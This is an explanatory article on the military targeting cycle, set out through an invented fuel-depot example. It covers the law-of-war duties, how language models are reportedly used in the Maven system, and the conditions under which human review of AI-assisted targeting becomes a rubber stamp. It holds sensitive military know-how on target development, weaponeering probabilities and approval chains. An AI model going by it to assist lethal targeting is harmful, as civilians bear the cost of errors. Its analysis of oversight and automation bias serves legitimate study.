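# Which Steps of Military Targeting Language Models Can Assist While Humans Still Judge

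## How a military target is chosen, approved and struck

Military targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, choose the means, and assess whether the attack worked. Staff officers do most of this work at desks. They collect reports about an enemy, identify the places, people and equipment the enemy depends on, check each one against the law and the commander's aims, match a weapon to it, and later study the damage. Much of this is reading and writing, and armed forces have started to give parts of it to language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise, rank and draft in ordinary language. Whether a model can do a given part while a person still makes the judgments depends on what that part involves.

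The fullest public description of the process is American. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase cycle for joint forces, meaning forces from more than one service. It defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. A target can be a facility, a person, an organisation, a piece of equipment, or a virtual object such as a set of files. The cycle covers jamming, cyber attack and persuasion as well as bombing, and staffs may work on several phases at once. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), for a ten-day course that trains US and allied officers in targeting, uses the same phases and names.

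### One depot through six phases

Take an invented fuel depot, a walled compound of seven warehouses and three tanks outside a river town.

Before anyone looks at the compound, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in the operation, decides what the attacks should achieve. This is phase 1, "commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent." Planners and intelligence analysts draft proposed objectives, drawing on direction from the President and the Secretary of Defense. The commander then issues guidance that sets priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, the actions forces may take, and any delegation of the power to approve targets. The staff also needs measures that will show later whether the plan is working. Here the objective is to leave the enemy's forward brigades short of fuel within two weeks, and the measure is the number of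 fuel trucks that reach them each day. Staffs will check every later proposal against that objective, and can ask the commander to change it if no available attack would achieve it.

The depot enters the process in phase 2, target development and prioritization. An imagery analyst notices tanker trucks queueing at the compound, and two days later an intercepted call mentions a delivery there. Before the depot can become a target, analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system of refineries, pipelines, depots and trucks, and estimate how much each piece matters and how easily the enemy could do without it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list factors for this, including "depth" (the time between a disruption and its effect on the system's output), "recuperation" (the time and cost of restoring the function) and reserves. Analysts can rule out a target on any one of these factors. For example,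 if the forward brigades hold three weeks of fuel, burning the depot cannot meet a two-week objective.

They turn out to hold four days' worth. The targeting staff opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages with the imagery, coordinates, intelligence and legal notes on the compound. The depot is first listed as a nomination, then as a candidate once the folder meets set standards, and it can join a list of approved targets only after validation.

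Before a target is validated, intelligence agencies may vet it by reviewing whether the supporting intelligence is sound. The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional and reserve it for targets that analysts might easily mischaracterise or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. An unfavourable reply does not bind the commander. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), vetting also does not assess compliance with the law of war, so a target can pass vetting and still be unlawful. That assessment comes at target validation, when a board checks that the target matches its description in the file, that it serves the commander's guidance, and that forces may attack it under the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when they may fire.

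The folder on the depot still shows seven warehouses in one compound, but two years ago the owner fenced off the northernmost one and rented it to an aid group, which runs a clinic there. An analyst compares last week's imagery with the older picture and sees the fence, a second gate and an ambulance. The staff puts the clinic on the no-strike list, a database of places, such as hospitals and schools, that are protected from attack unless their status changes. The board validates the rest of the compound and puts it on the restricted target list, on the condition that forces attack it only at night.

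Missing such a fence can be catastrophic. On 28 February 2026, a US Tomahawk missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in an attack that killed at least 165 people. A preliminary US inquiry traced the error to outdated data that still labelled the building as part of the naval base next door. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the case published by Just Security, places the likely failure in phase 2.

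Once the depot is validated, the air component (the part of the joint force that runs air operations) nominates it for a particular day's attacks. Staff merge all the components' nominations into one ranked draft, the joint integrated prioritized target list, and draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out. The line is an estimate, so some targets above it may not be struck that day, while some below it may be.

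Most of phase 3, capabilities analysis, is engineering. Weapons specialists called weaponeers use the folder to develop a set of options. They pick the elements whose loss would stop the depot working, here the pump house and the tanks, assign possible means to each, discard what is not feasible and estimate the effects. To size an attack, they need the target's dimensions and hardness, the height and angle of delivery, and the probability of damage that the commander wants. If one bomb has a 0.7 chance of wrecking the pump house, and two bombs fail independently, the pair has a 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 chance. If a single aircraft carries both and has a 0.9 chance of getting through, the figure drops to about 0.82. The Joint Chiefs warn that such estimates hold only for the conditions they assume and that minor changes to an attack can make them inaccurate. Certified staff also produce a collateral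 damage estimate, which uses a set method to forecast harm to civilians and civilian objects, here chiefly the clinic.

The commander makes the formal decision in phase 4, commander's decision and force assignment. This phase draws on the draft list, the weapon options, the estimates and the state of friendly forces. Component planners assign aircraft, munitions and surveillance to each target, operations and intelligence staffs brief the plan, and the commander approves the list, rejects it or approves it with changes. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the limits for that theatre of war, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The phase ends with tasking orders. The commander decides from a briefing, after targeting staff have condensed the folder into a short target brief and planners have condensed the plan into a summary, so the information the commander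 can weigh depends on what they kept. For the depot, the commander approves the pump house and the two southern tanks but removes the northern tank, which stands forty metres from the clinic wall. The commander has no formula for this decision, and the Joint Chiefs expressly forbid authorising a strike on casualty figures alone.

In phase 5, mission planning and force execution, the order reaches a squadron. The crew and the unit's planners work out routes, timing and weapon settings while the operations centre watches for changes, such as friendly troops moving close or the depot losing its importance. Before the crew releases a weapon, there must be positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that what they are about to hit is a lawful target. On the night of the strike, a drone shows three buses in the yard. The operations centre holds the aircraft for forty minutes until the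 buses leave, and then the crew drops its bombs. If it had become apparent that the depot was no longer a lawful objective, the law would have required them to cancel or suspend the attack. This phase produces the strike and the crew's mission report.

In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts use that report, fresh imagery and the measures from phase 1 to assess the damage in stages, from physical damage to the effect on the enemy's whole system. They also report how the weapons performed and what civilian harm they did, and recommend whether to attack again. By morning they can see that the pump house is gone, one tank has burned out while the other still stands, and the blast has broken the clinic's windows. The state of the brigades takes longer to establish. Deliveries fall from forty trucks a day to twelve, then climb back to twenty-five as the enemy rigs portable pumps. Somebody has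 to decide whether twenty-five means the strike has failed or is working slowly. If the analysts recommend another strike, the depot goes back into the cycle.

### When there is no time

The attack on the depot is deliberate targeting, a strike the staff prepared in advance on a known target. Dynamic targeting, often done within minutes or hours, deals with targets that staffs find, or that change, too late for the planned process. The two differ only in timing. *Army Targeting* allows weeks or months to develop a target at joint headquarters and perhaps minutes to hours in units close to the fighting.

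Say a convoy of twelve tankers leaves the depot on the evening before the strike. The staff handles it in six quicker steps, which sit inside phase 5:

1. **Find.** A sensor detects vehicles that fit the commander's criteria well enough to merit a closer look.
2. **Fix.** More sensors turn on them until analysts have positive identification, a precise location and an estimate of how long the convoy will stay exposed.
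3. **Track.** Operators keep it in view. If they lose it, they have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.
4. **Target.** Operations staff validate the convoy against the guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, check the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval.
5. **Engage.** The order goes to the aircraft, and the crew attacks.
6. **Assess.** Analysts take a first look at the result, which can confirm a miss but seldom supports a recommendation to strike again.

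Planned targets pass through these steps too, mainly as confirmation of earlier decisions.

On paper, the same general standards of intelligence apply to the convoy as to the depot. The Joint Chiefs concede that staffs may know a dynamic target in less detail, and they count it as fully developed once the intelligence is sufficient for the operational and legal requirements, which leaves considerable room for judgment. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps itself, with a much shorter approval. To compensate, commanders decide beforehand which targets justify haste and how much risk they will accept for each. Only the joint force commander may place a target in the most urgent class, time-sensitive targets. Commanders therefore weigh lives against advantage partly in advance and in general terms, before anyone has seen the convoy.

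Other doctrines divide the same work differently. US Army units can use a four-step process, "decide, detect, deliver, assess", in which the commander first approves a list of the most valuable kinds of target and guidance for attacking them, and the unit then searches for those targets. The checks are less formal. The unit usually does its own vetting, and the commander validates a target by approving an entry on a list. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016) adds "exploit" to the dynamic sequence, and the United States attached reservations to its passage on choosing the least harmful target. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which replaced it, defines a target more broadly than US doctrine does, and the United States reserves the right to follow its own.

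### Three legal duties

Commanders also use the cycle to carry out three duties under the law of war. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but the rules on defining and verifying a target are widely regarded as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The depot meets both conditions at the time of the attack. The clinic does not, even though it was once a warehouse. Objects further from the front are harder to classify. The United States reads the definition to cover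 objects that sustain a war effort as well as those that serve the fighting, which the treaty's wording does not spell out.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the commander anticipates. There is no fixed formula for weighing the two. Just Security points out that relying on expectations is a weakness, because an officer who sincerely believes a building is empty can pass the test with a false figure. The protection the test gives civilians therefore depends on how carefully someone checked.

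The third duty, to take feasible precautions, addresses this. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is not civilian, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and take constant care to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Much more is feasible for a fixed depot that analysts have watched for months than for a convoy about to enter a tunnel. In the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described the manual's new section on verifying targets. She insisted that the law still leaves commanders free to decide quickly, in good faith, on the information they have.

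In cases of doubt, the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is civilian. For years, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained this presumption. Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* attributes that denial to legal mistakes, including improper citation of sources. The July 2023 revision reversed the manual's position. The new text, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, requires commanders to presume protection "unless the information available at the time indicates" a military objective, and treats the presumption as the starting point for a good-faith judgement. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, called the changes significant but confusing to implement.

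The two rules differ slightly. The treaty's rule depends on whether there is doubt, and mixed evidence leaves room for it. The American rule depends on what the available information indicates, and even old information can indicate something firmly. Everything in the original depot folder indicated that the clinic was a warehouse, so nobody reading it had a reason to doubt, and a presumption would not have saved the clinic. An analyst looked at the newer imagery because of the duty to verify.

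### Who decides, and what kind of work it is

| Phase | Mostly gathering or calculation | Needs a person to weigh evidence or values | Who does the weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Assembling plans and intelligence | What the attacks are for, and how much risk is acceptable | Commander |
| 2. Target development | Collecting reports, building the folder, keeping lists up to date | What the site is, whether forces may attack it, how high it ranks | Analyst, targeting officer and lawyer, then the validating board or commander |
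| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapon effects, aimpoints, collateral damage figures | How far to trust the estimates, and which side effects matter | Weaponeer and collateral damage analyst |
| 4. Decision | Matching aircraft and munitions to targets | Whether civilian harm would be excessive, and whether to strike | Commander, with the lawyer's advice |
| 5. Execution | Routes, timing, tracking | Whether this is the target, and whether anything has changed | Crew and operations centre |
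| 6. Assessment | Comparing images, counting hits | Whether the strike achieved its purpose, whom it harmed, whether to repeat it | Analyst, then commander |

The division into columns is approximate. Counting trucks is gathering until someone has to decide whether a blurred shape is a fuel tanker or a milk tanker. That decision is a judgement about evidence, and lives depend on it.

The intelligence analyst is responsible for describing the target and keeping that description current. The targeting officer runs the process, builds the target lists, and makes sure everyone on the team has the rules of engagement. Neither replaces the lawyer; the staff course at the Joint Targeting School spends one hour out of about sixty-four on the law of war. Military lawyers at each level of command review targets for legality, but they advise and do not approve, and their review starts from the facts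 in the target folder. A Just Security article observes that at Minab, a legal review of the same outdated data would not have exposed the mistake. The article assigns part of the duty to verify to everyone in the approval chain, including targeting officers, lawyers and the commander.

The commander has final authority over targets and acceptable risk, and can delegate that authority or keep it. After approval, only the people carrying out the attack can still stop it, and how much they can see of the target varies widely. An aircrew with a camera may notice buses in a yard, while sailors launching a cruise missile from a ship hundreds of kilometres away have only a set of coordinates.

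## What language models do in targeting systems now

A modern targeting platform combines software that recognises objects in pictures, software that scores and matches, and language models. News reports about "AI targeting" often describe these as a single program, but they fail in different ways, so a person has to check each one differently.

### Boxes, scores and sentences

Computer vision software is trained on pictures in which people have marked the trucks, launchers and ships, and it then labels similar shapes in new pictures. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and intelligence platform, each detected object appears on the analyst's screen inside a yellow box. The software might draw eleven boxes in the fuel depot's yard, all labelled "truck".

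US forces used AI to assist targeting in combat before they had language models on their classified networks. After American strikes in Iraq in early 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify possible threats. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in wars, describes this as the first such public statement about individual strikes.

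Testers can measure how often the boxes are correct by running the software on images whose contents they already know. According to Pentagon data from 2024, cited in an article carried by Air Force Times, Maven was correct roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A Ukrainian developer quoted in the same article complained that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The Pentagon's figures are too old to describe the software now in use, but analysts could use current figures to judge how far to trust a box.

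Matching algorithms take in numbers and return a ranking. Once a user has picked a target, Maven can propose aircraft or launchers and rank them by time to strike, distance and fuel. If someone entered the wrong fuel state for a jet, the ranking will be wrong, but a planner who doubts it can check the inputs and correct the error.

Language models can work on prose without anyone defining categories in advance. This suits them to target development, but it also makes their output hard to check.

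Suppose a model summarises the folder on the depot like this: "The compound comprises seven warehouses, all in military use, with tanker traffic on most nights." An analyst can check a box around a truck in a second or two by looking at the pixels inside it, but checking this sentence takes longer because its three claims may come from three reports written in different years. The analyst also can't tell from the wording whether the model copied "all in military use" faithfully from an old report, inferred it from the word "compound", or hallucinated it, meaning that it produced a false statement as if it were fact.

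Citations solve part of the problem. The analyst can open the cited report, find seven warehouses in it, and confirm that the model copied the number correctly. She still will not learn that last week's imagery shows a fence and an ambulance, because nothing in the sentence marks the omission. To find it, she would have to go through the material the model did not use, which is the work the summary was meant to save her. Vision software can miss a truck too, but the truck is still in the picture for her to see. Summaries are also harder to score in bulk, because a model could do well on tests that count invented facts or ask questions with known answers and still leave out the clinic.

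### How a model reaches Maven's data

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to bring AI into military work, starting with the analysis of drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the most detailed public description of the present platform. It draws partly on Palantir's demonstrations and unpublished documents, so it is better evidence of what the tools are for than of how officers use them under pressure.

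By that account, Maven mainly puts many data sources on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can select a detected object, compare ways of striking it, order the strike and watch the result without changing systems.

A language model has no live access to any of this on its own. Palantir connects one through software it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP. Such connections generally work by passing text back and forth. Suppose an officer types, "Which fuel sites near the river had tanker traffic this week?" The platform sends the model the question and a description of the tools the model may call. The model first returns a request, in a fixed format, to search the vehicle detections near the river. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result, perhaps four sites with truck counts, to the model's input. The model can then request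 documents on each site, and the platform retrieves the ones that seem to match best. The model uses the search results and documents to write a paragraph and, if the officer asked for one, a ranking.

Mistakes can enter at any of these points. The search may use a different spelling of the river's name. The retrieval step may return a two-year-old folder and miss last week's imagery, or the model may merge two depots into one. The model's tools determine what it can do with a mistake, and whoever configures those tools decides whether it can only read information or can also send a proposed action to someone else's screen.

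CSIS names three of Maven's language-model tools. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic gives staff a no-code way to build small functions that run on a language model. Another use, a clerical one, is a searchable library of the rules on which intelligence the United States may disclose to which partner.

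Some advertised functions go well beyond looking things up. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an assistant took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces and analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. A model's interpretation of intent is a hypothesis for the analyst to test.

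### The claims about speed and staffing

CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, ten times what it considers possible before the platform. That count also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were in range and how many targets analysts already had on file. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the United States has compiled its target list for the region over decades. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. An opening day at three times that average is roughly what one would expect from a force working through a prepared list. The 1,000 strikes therefore suggest that Maven could handle a very heavy load, but they are poor evidence of how fast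 AI can find and develop a new target.

Only one of the published figures is for language models alone. An unnamed NGA official told Manson, whose book *Project Maven* CSIS cites, that they make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is now fifty times faster than it was. But CSIS gives no starting point, task or error rate for the official's estimate, and "targeting speed" could mean anything from the time to find a truck to the time to approve a strike.

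The staffing claim is better sourced. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people. This cell matched the performance of the one that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The comparison comes from a 2024 study by CSET, an outside research centre at Georgetown University, and it is clear which two cells are being compared, although one was fighting a war and the other was on exercise. Claude, Anthropic's language model, cannot have produced this gain, because the corps had already demonstrated it when Palantir announced in November 2024 that it was bringing Claude to classified networks.

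Much of that gain probably came from putting the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. By that rough estimate, one analyst could do the work of about 33 if software removed the collecting entirely. A cut from 2,000 people to 20 is a factor of 100, so another factor of three would have to come from faster analysis or from posts that the 2003 cell never really needed.

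The largest claim comes from a vendor, Palantir. In October 2026 its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the interview, in which Sankar also denied that AI picks the targets. Four hours for 1,000 strikes is a little over 14 seconds each. Nobody can read a target folder in that time, so the figure makes sense only if other people have already validated every target and the planner is putting them together into a plan.

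None of these numbers measures accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. Shabibi's (2026) investigation for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Deaths can rise after a force adopts a tool even if the tool has not made its targeting worse. A force that strikes ten times as often with the same error rate will make ten times as many mistakes, and the number of mistakes matters more than the rate to people living near the targets.

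### What Claude did in the Iran war

When the war began on 28 February 2026, Claude was the model behind Maven's language tools. Within days The Washington Post, in a report relayed by the technology news site The Decoder, cited unnamed people as saying that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and issued precise coordinates. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal as reporting that Central Command had used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battles.

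Other reporters described a smaller role. The New York Times (2026) wrote on 11 March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti, who spoke to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, reported that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven itself can suggest targets and help rank them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, similarly reports that Claude helps to coordinate Maven's other modules and makes them simpler to operate. It adds that the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage predate language models.

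Klare gives the broadest account, in which commanders use the combined system to generate target lists by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and to rank them. The system then reviews damage reports and produces new lists within minutes. Klare names no source for that passage.

The claims also grew as outlets repeated them. The Post reported hundreds of suggested targets and, separately, 1,000 targets struck on the first day. The second figure appears in the reprint of the Post article's opening in The News, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). A later article in The Decoder, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, instead reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

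Part of the disagreement may come from how the software is built. An officer who types a request and gets back a ranked list will naturally say that Claude produced it, even if a database search found the sites and an older algorithm scored them. In that case, an engineer could truthfully say that Claude does not create targets.

The narrower account is better supported, because three outlets arrived at versions of it and it fits the tools that CSIS describes. Claude probably retrieved and summarised material, helped to pick out points of interest, and served as a way of operating the rest of Maven. Maven and Claude together probably also produced ranked suggestions, though the evidence for that comes from anonymous sources. No good source supports the claim that Claude chose targets by itself. These conclusions could change if the Pentagon publishes its inquiry into the Minab school strike,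 which was still unpublished in late October. Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

A language model can contribute to harm even if it only writes summaries and never proposes a target. If a summary leaves out a clinic, everyone who later reads the target folder may miss it.

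### The models in service in late 2026

Maven no longer uses Claude. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The military nevertheless kept using Claude in the opening phase of the war because it could not quickly put another model on its classified systems (Fortune, March 2026).

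The best evidence on the replacements comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said in September that all of the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026).

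A few days later, Sankar gave a longer list that includes models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can download and run themselves. His list covers the whole department, so ChatGPT and Grok are the only two models that a senior official has specifically said are in Maven. According to Sankar, the users who build an application choose its model.

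This protects the Pentagon from depending on one company, which Michael called a past mistake, but it also makes Maven harder to evaluate. Two headquarters may run the same summarising tool on different models, and one model may leave out details that the other keeps. Test results for Claude do not carry over to Grok. Michael's comparison was about preference and speed, which would not show whether a summary of the depot mentions the clinic.

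The number of Maven users is growing. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands in October. NATO allies also use Maven, but CSIS does not specify which of them have the language tools.

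## When human review is real and when it is a rubber stamp

Officials and vendors who defend AI in targeting usually point out that a person still decides. An outsider can check that claim only if judgment is defined so that evidence could show it was absent. One workable definition is that a reviewer judges a target if she would have answered differently had the file been wrong. If she would have approved it either way, she is a rubber stamp, whatever her rank. Nobody can observe what she would have done, but she can answer differently only if she has time, evidence that does not come from the tool, the competence to spot an error, the authority to refuse without penalty, and a record of reasons.

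Take the fuel depot again, with the model's summary that puts all seven warehouses in military use and leaves out the clinic. An officer on the validating board must approve the target or send it back. With everything she needs, she opens last week's imagery, sees the fence and the ambulance, refuses, and writes down why. Remove any one condition and the clinic stays in the target:

- No time. She has forty files to clear by six in the morning, which leaves three minutes for the depot. Comparing the old and new imagery takes ten.
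- No outside evidence. She has an hour, but she can open only the summary and the old folder behind it. Both describe seven military warehouses, so she reads carefully and approves.
- No competence. She has the imagery but has never learned to read it. The fence looks like a shadow and the ambulance like a van.
- No authority. She recognises the clinic. The last officer who held up a target lost his post a week later, so she adds a note about "some uncertainty" and approves.
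- No record. She refuses with a click and gives no reason. The next night the depot comes round again with the same summary, and a colleague approves it.

An inspector could check all five conditions using logs, personnel files and a few test cases with planted errors. More of one condition does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a second hour with the same summary would not have helped her. Meeting all five does not guarantee a good decision, since a reviewer can still defer to the system's output.

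### The arithmetic of volume

Let N be the number of proposed targets, e the share that are wrongly classified, and d the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Then:

wrong approvals = N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of 100 targets are wrong (e = 2%) and reviewers catch 80% of the errors (d = 80%). On average, two targets are wrong and 0.4 are wrongly approved. Now suppose that a better tool halves e to 1%, but staff use it to process 1,000 targets, and at this pace reviewers catch only half the errors. Ten targets are then wrong and five are approved, more than twelve times as many as before. Even the rate of wrong approvals per target rises, from 0.4% to 0.5%, because the decline in review outweighs the improvement in the tool. To get back to 0.4 wrong approvals, reviewers would have to catch 96% of the errors.

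The fall in d is a reasonable assumption. Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets if they take no breaks and do no other work. That is far more than the disputed 20 seconds that reporters described for some approvals in Gaza. But if an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer must each review every target separately, each review can take only 4.8 minutes on average. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are most likely to skip independent checks when their mental load is heavy. This calculation suits new targets, which staff have to check from scratch, better than a largely prepared list like the one for the opening day of the Iran war.

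We can only guess how many new targets there might be. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) imagines a traditional process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty in a day. With the invented rates above, the slow process would pass 0.4 wrong targets a year and the fast one would pass about 91 a year.

The formula ignores lawful targets that reviewers wrongly refuse. A reviewer who refused every target would have a d of 100% but would be useless, so d means little unless we also know how often she refuses lawful targets.

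### When the reviewer and the tool share a record

The value of d depends on where the errors come from as well as on how good the reviewers are. Suppose that six of the ten wrong targets in the larger batch come from stale folders and four are the model's own mistakes, such as merging two depots into one. The reviewers work from the same folders as the model. They catch 80% of the model's mistakes, because the summary contradicts the folder, but none of the stale entries, because the summary matches the folder. They therefore catch 3.2 errors out of ten, so their d is 32%, and it falls towards zero as the share of errors that come from the shared folders rises.

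A second reviewer catches most of the model's mistakes that the first one missed, but this only reduces wrong approvals from 6.8 to about 6.2. Two reviewers who each independently caught 80% of all errors would have let through only 0.4. The calculation that gave two bombs a 0.91 chance of wrecking the pump house also assumed independence, but the reviewers here are not independent, because everyone in the chain reads the same sentence about seven warehouses. The outdated record behind the Minab strike was this kind of shared error.

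People and models can also miss the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 exercise in which US Army strategists used a language model to help work out a response to a Chinese cyber attack. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or the model's output. The lead facilitator noticed the omission because he had evidence from outside the exercise. He remembered what earlier classes had written when Taiwan was in the news.

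*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) is a more controlled study of what happens when the tool supplies the evidence. Raters assigned labels with different kinds of help from a model. Those who saw the most material were shown the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict together. When the model was wrong, their odds of choosing the correct label were less than half those of raters with no help. When the display left out the verdict, the drop was not statistically significant.

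### What people do with a machine's advice

Long before language models, psychologists were studying automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. They have also found algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine. Both appear in experiments on military tasks. How participants respond seems to depend largely on whether they can settle the question by looking for themselves.

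*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would change their judgement when a robot disagreed with them. The 135 laboratory participants and 423 online participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it was. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The online group would have scored about 35% if it had followed the robot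 every time.

These effects are large, and the participants took the task seriously, as shown by their greater reluctance to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. But they could not look at the image again, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so deferring to it was not obviously irrational. Although Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real targeting, the participants were in a similar position to a reviewer who has only a hunch to weigh against what the screen shows.

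Participants could check more for themselves in the aircraft experiments in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The 9,000 adults, from nine countries, had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Participants with some background in AI relied on it most. Their predicted chance of switching after AI advice reached 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include switches to correct advice, so they measure reliance rather than error.

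*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice alone, the statistical model's estimated rates are 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, though the design cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their first answers.

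That is the most encouraging result for human review, but it has limits. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public. The difference between the groups' results remains after a statistical control for practice scores, but a reviewer needs skill at the task, and not every reviewer has it. Everyone also committed to an answer before hearing the advice, whereas an officer who opens a target folder usually sees the tool's answer first. And the experiment tested only errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice. It could not test errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the tool raised no alarm, as when a summary leaves out a clinic.

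Advice may hardly matter when the evidence is plain. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets played remote gunners. They watched short videos and decided whether to shoot a stranger who held an object such as a rifle or a camera. Some clips carried labels like those that vision software produces, and some of these labels were false. The labels made no detectable difference. A small effect could have gone unnoticed with so few participants, but Dobos and colleagues' explanation that the cadets trusted their own eyes is believable.

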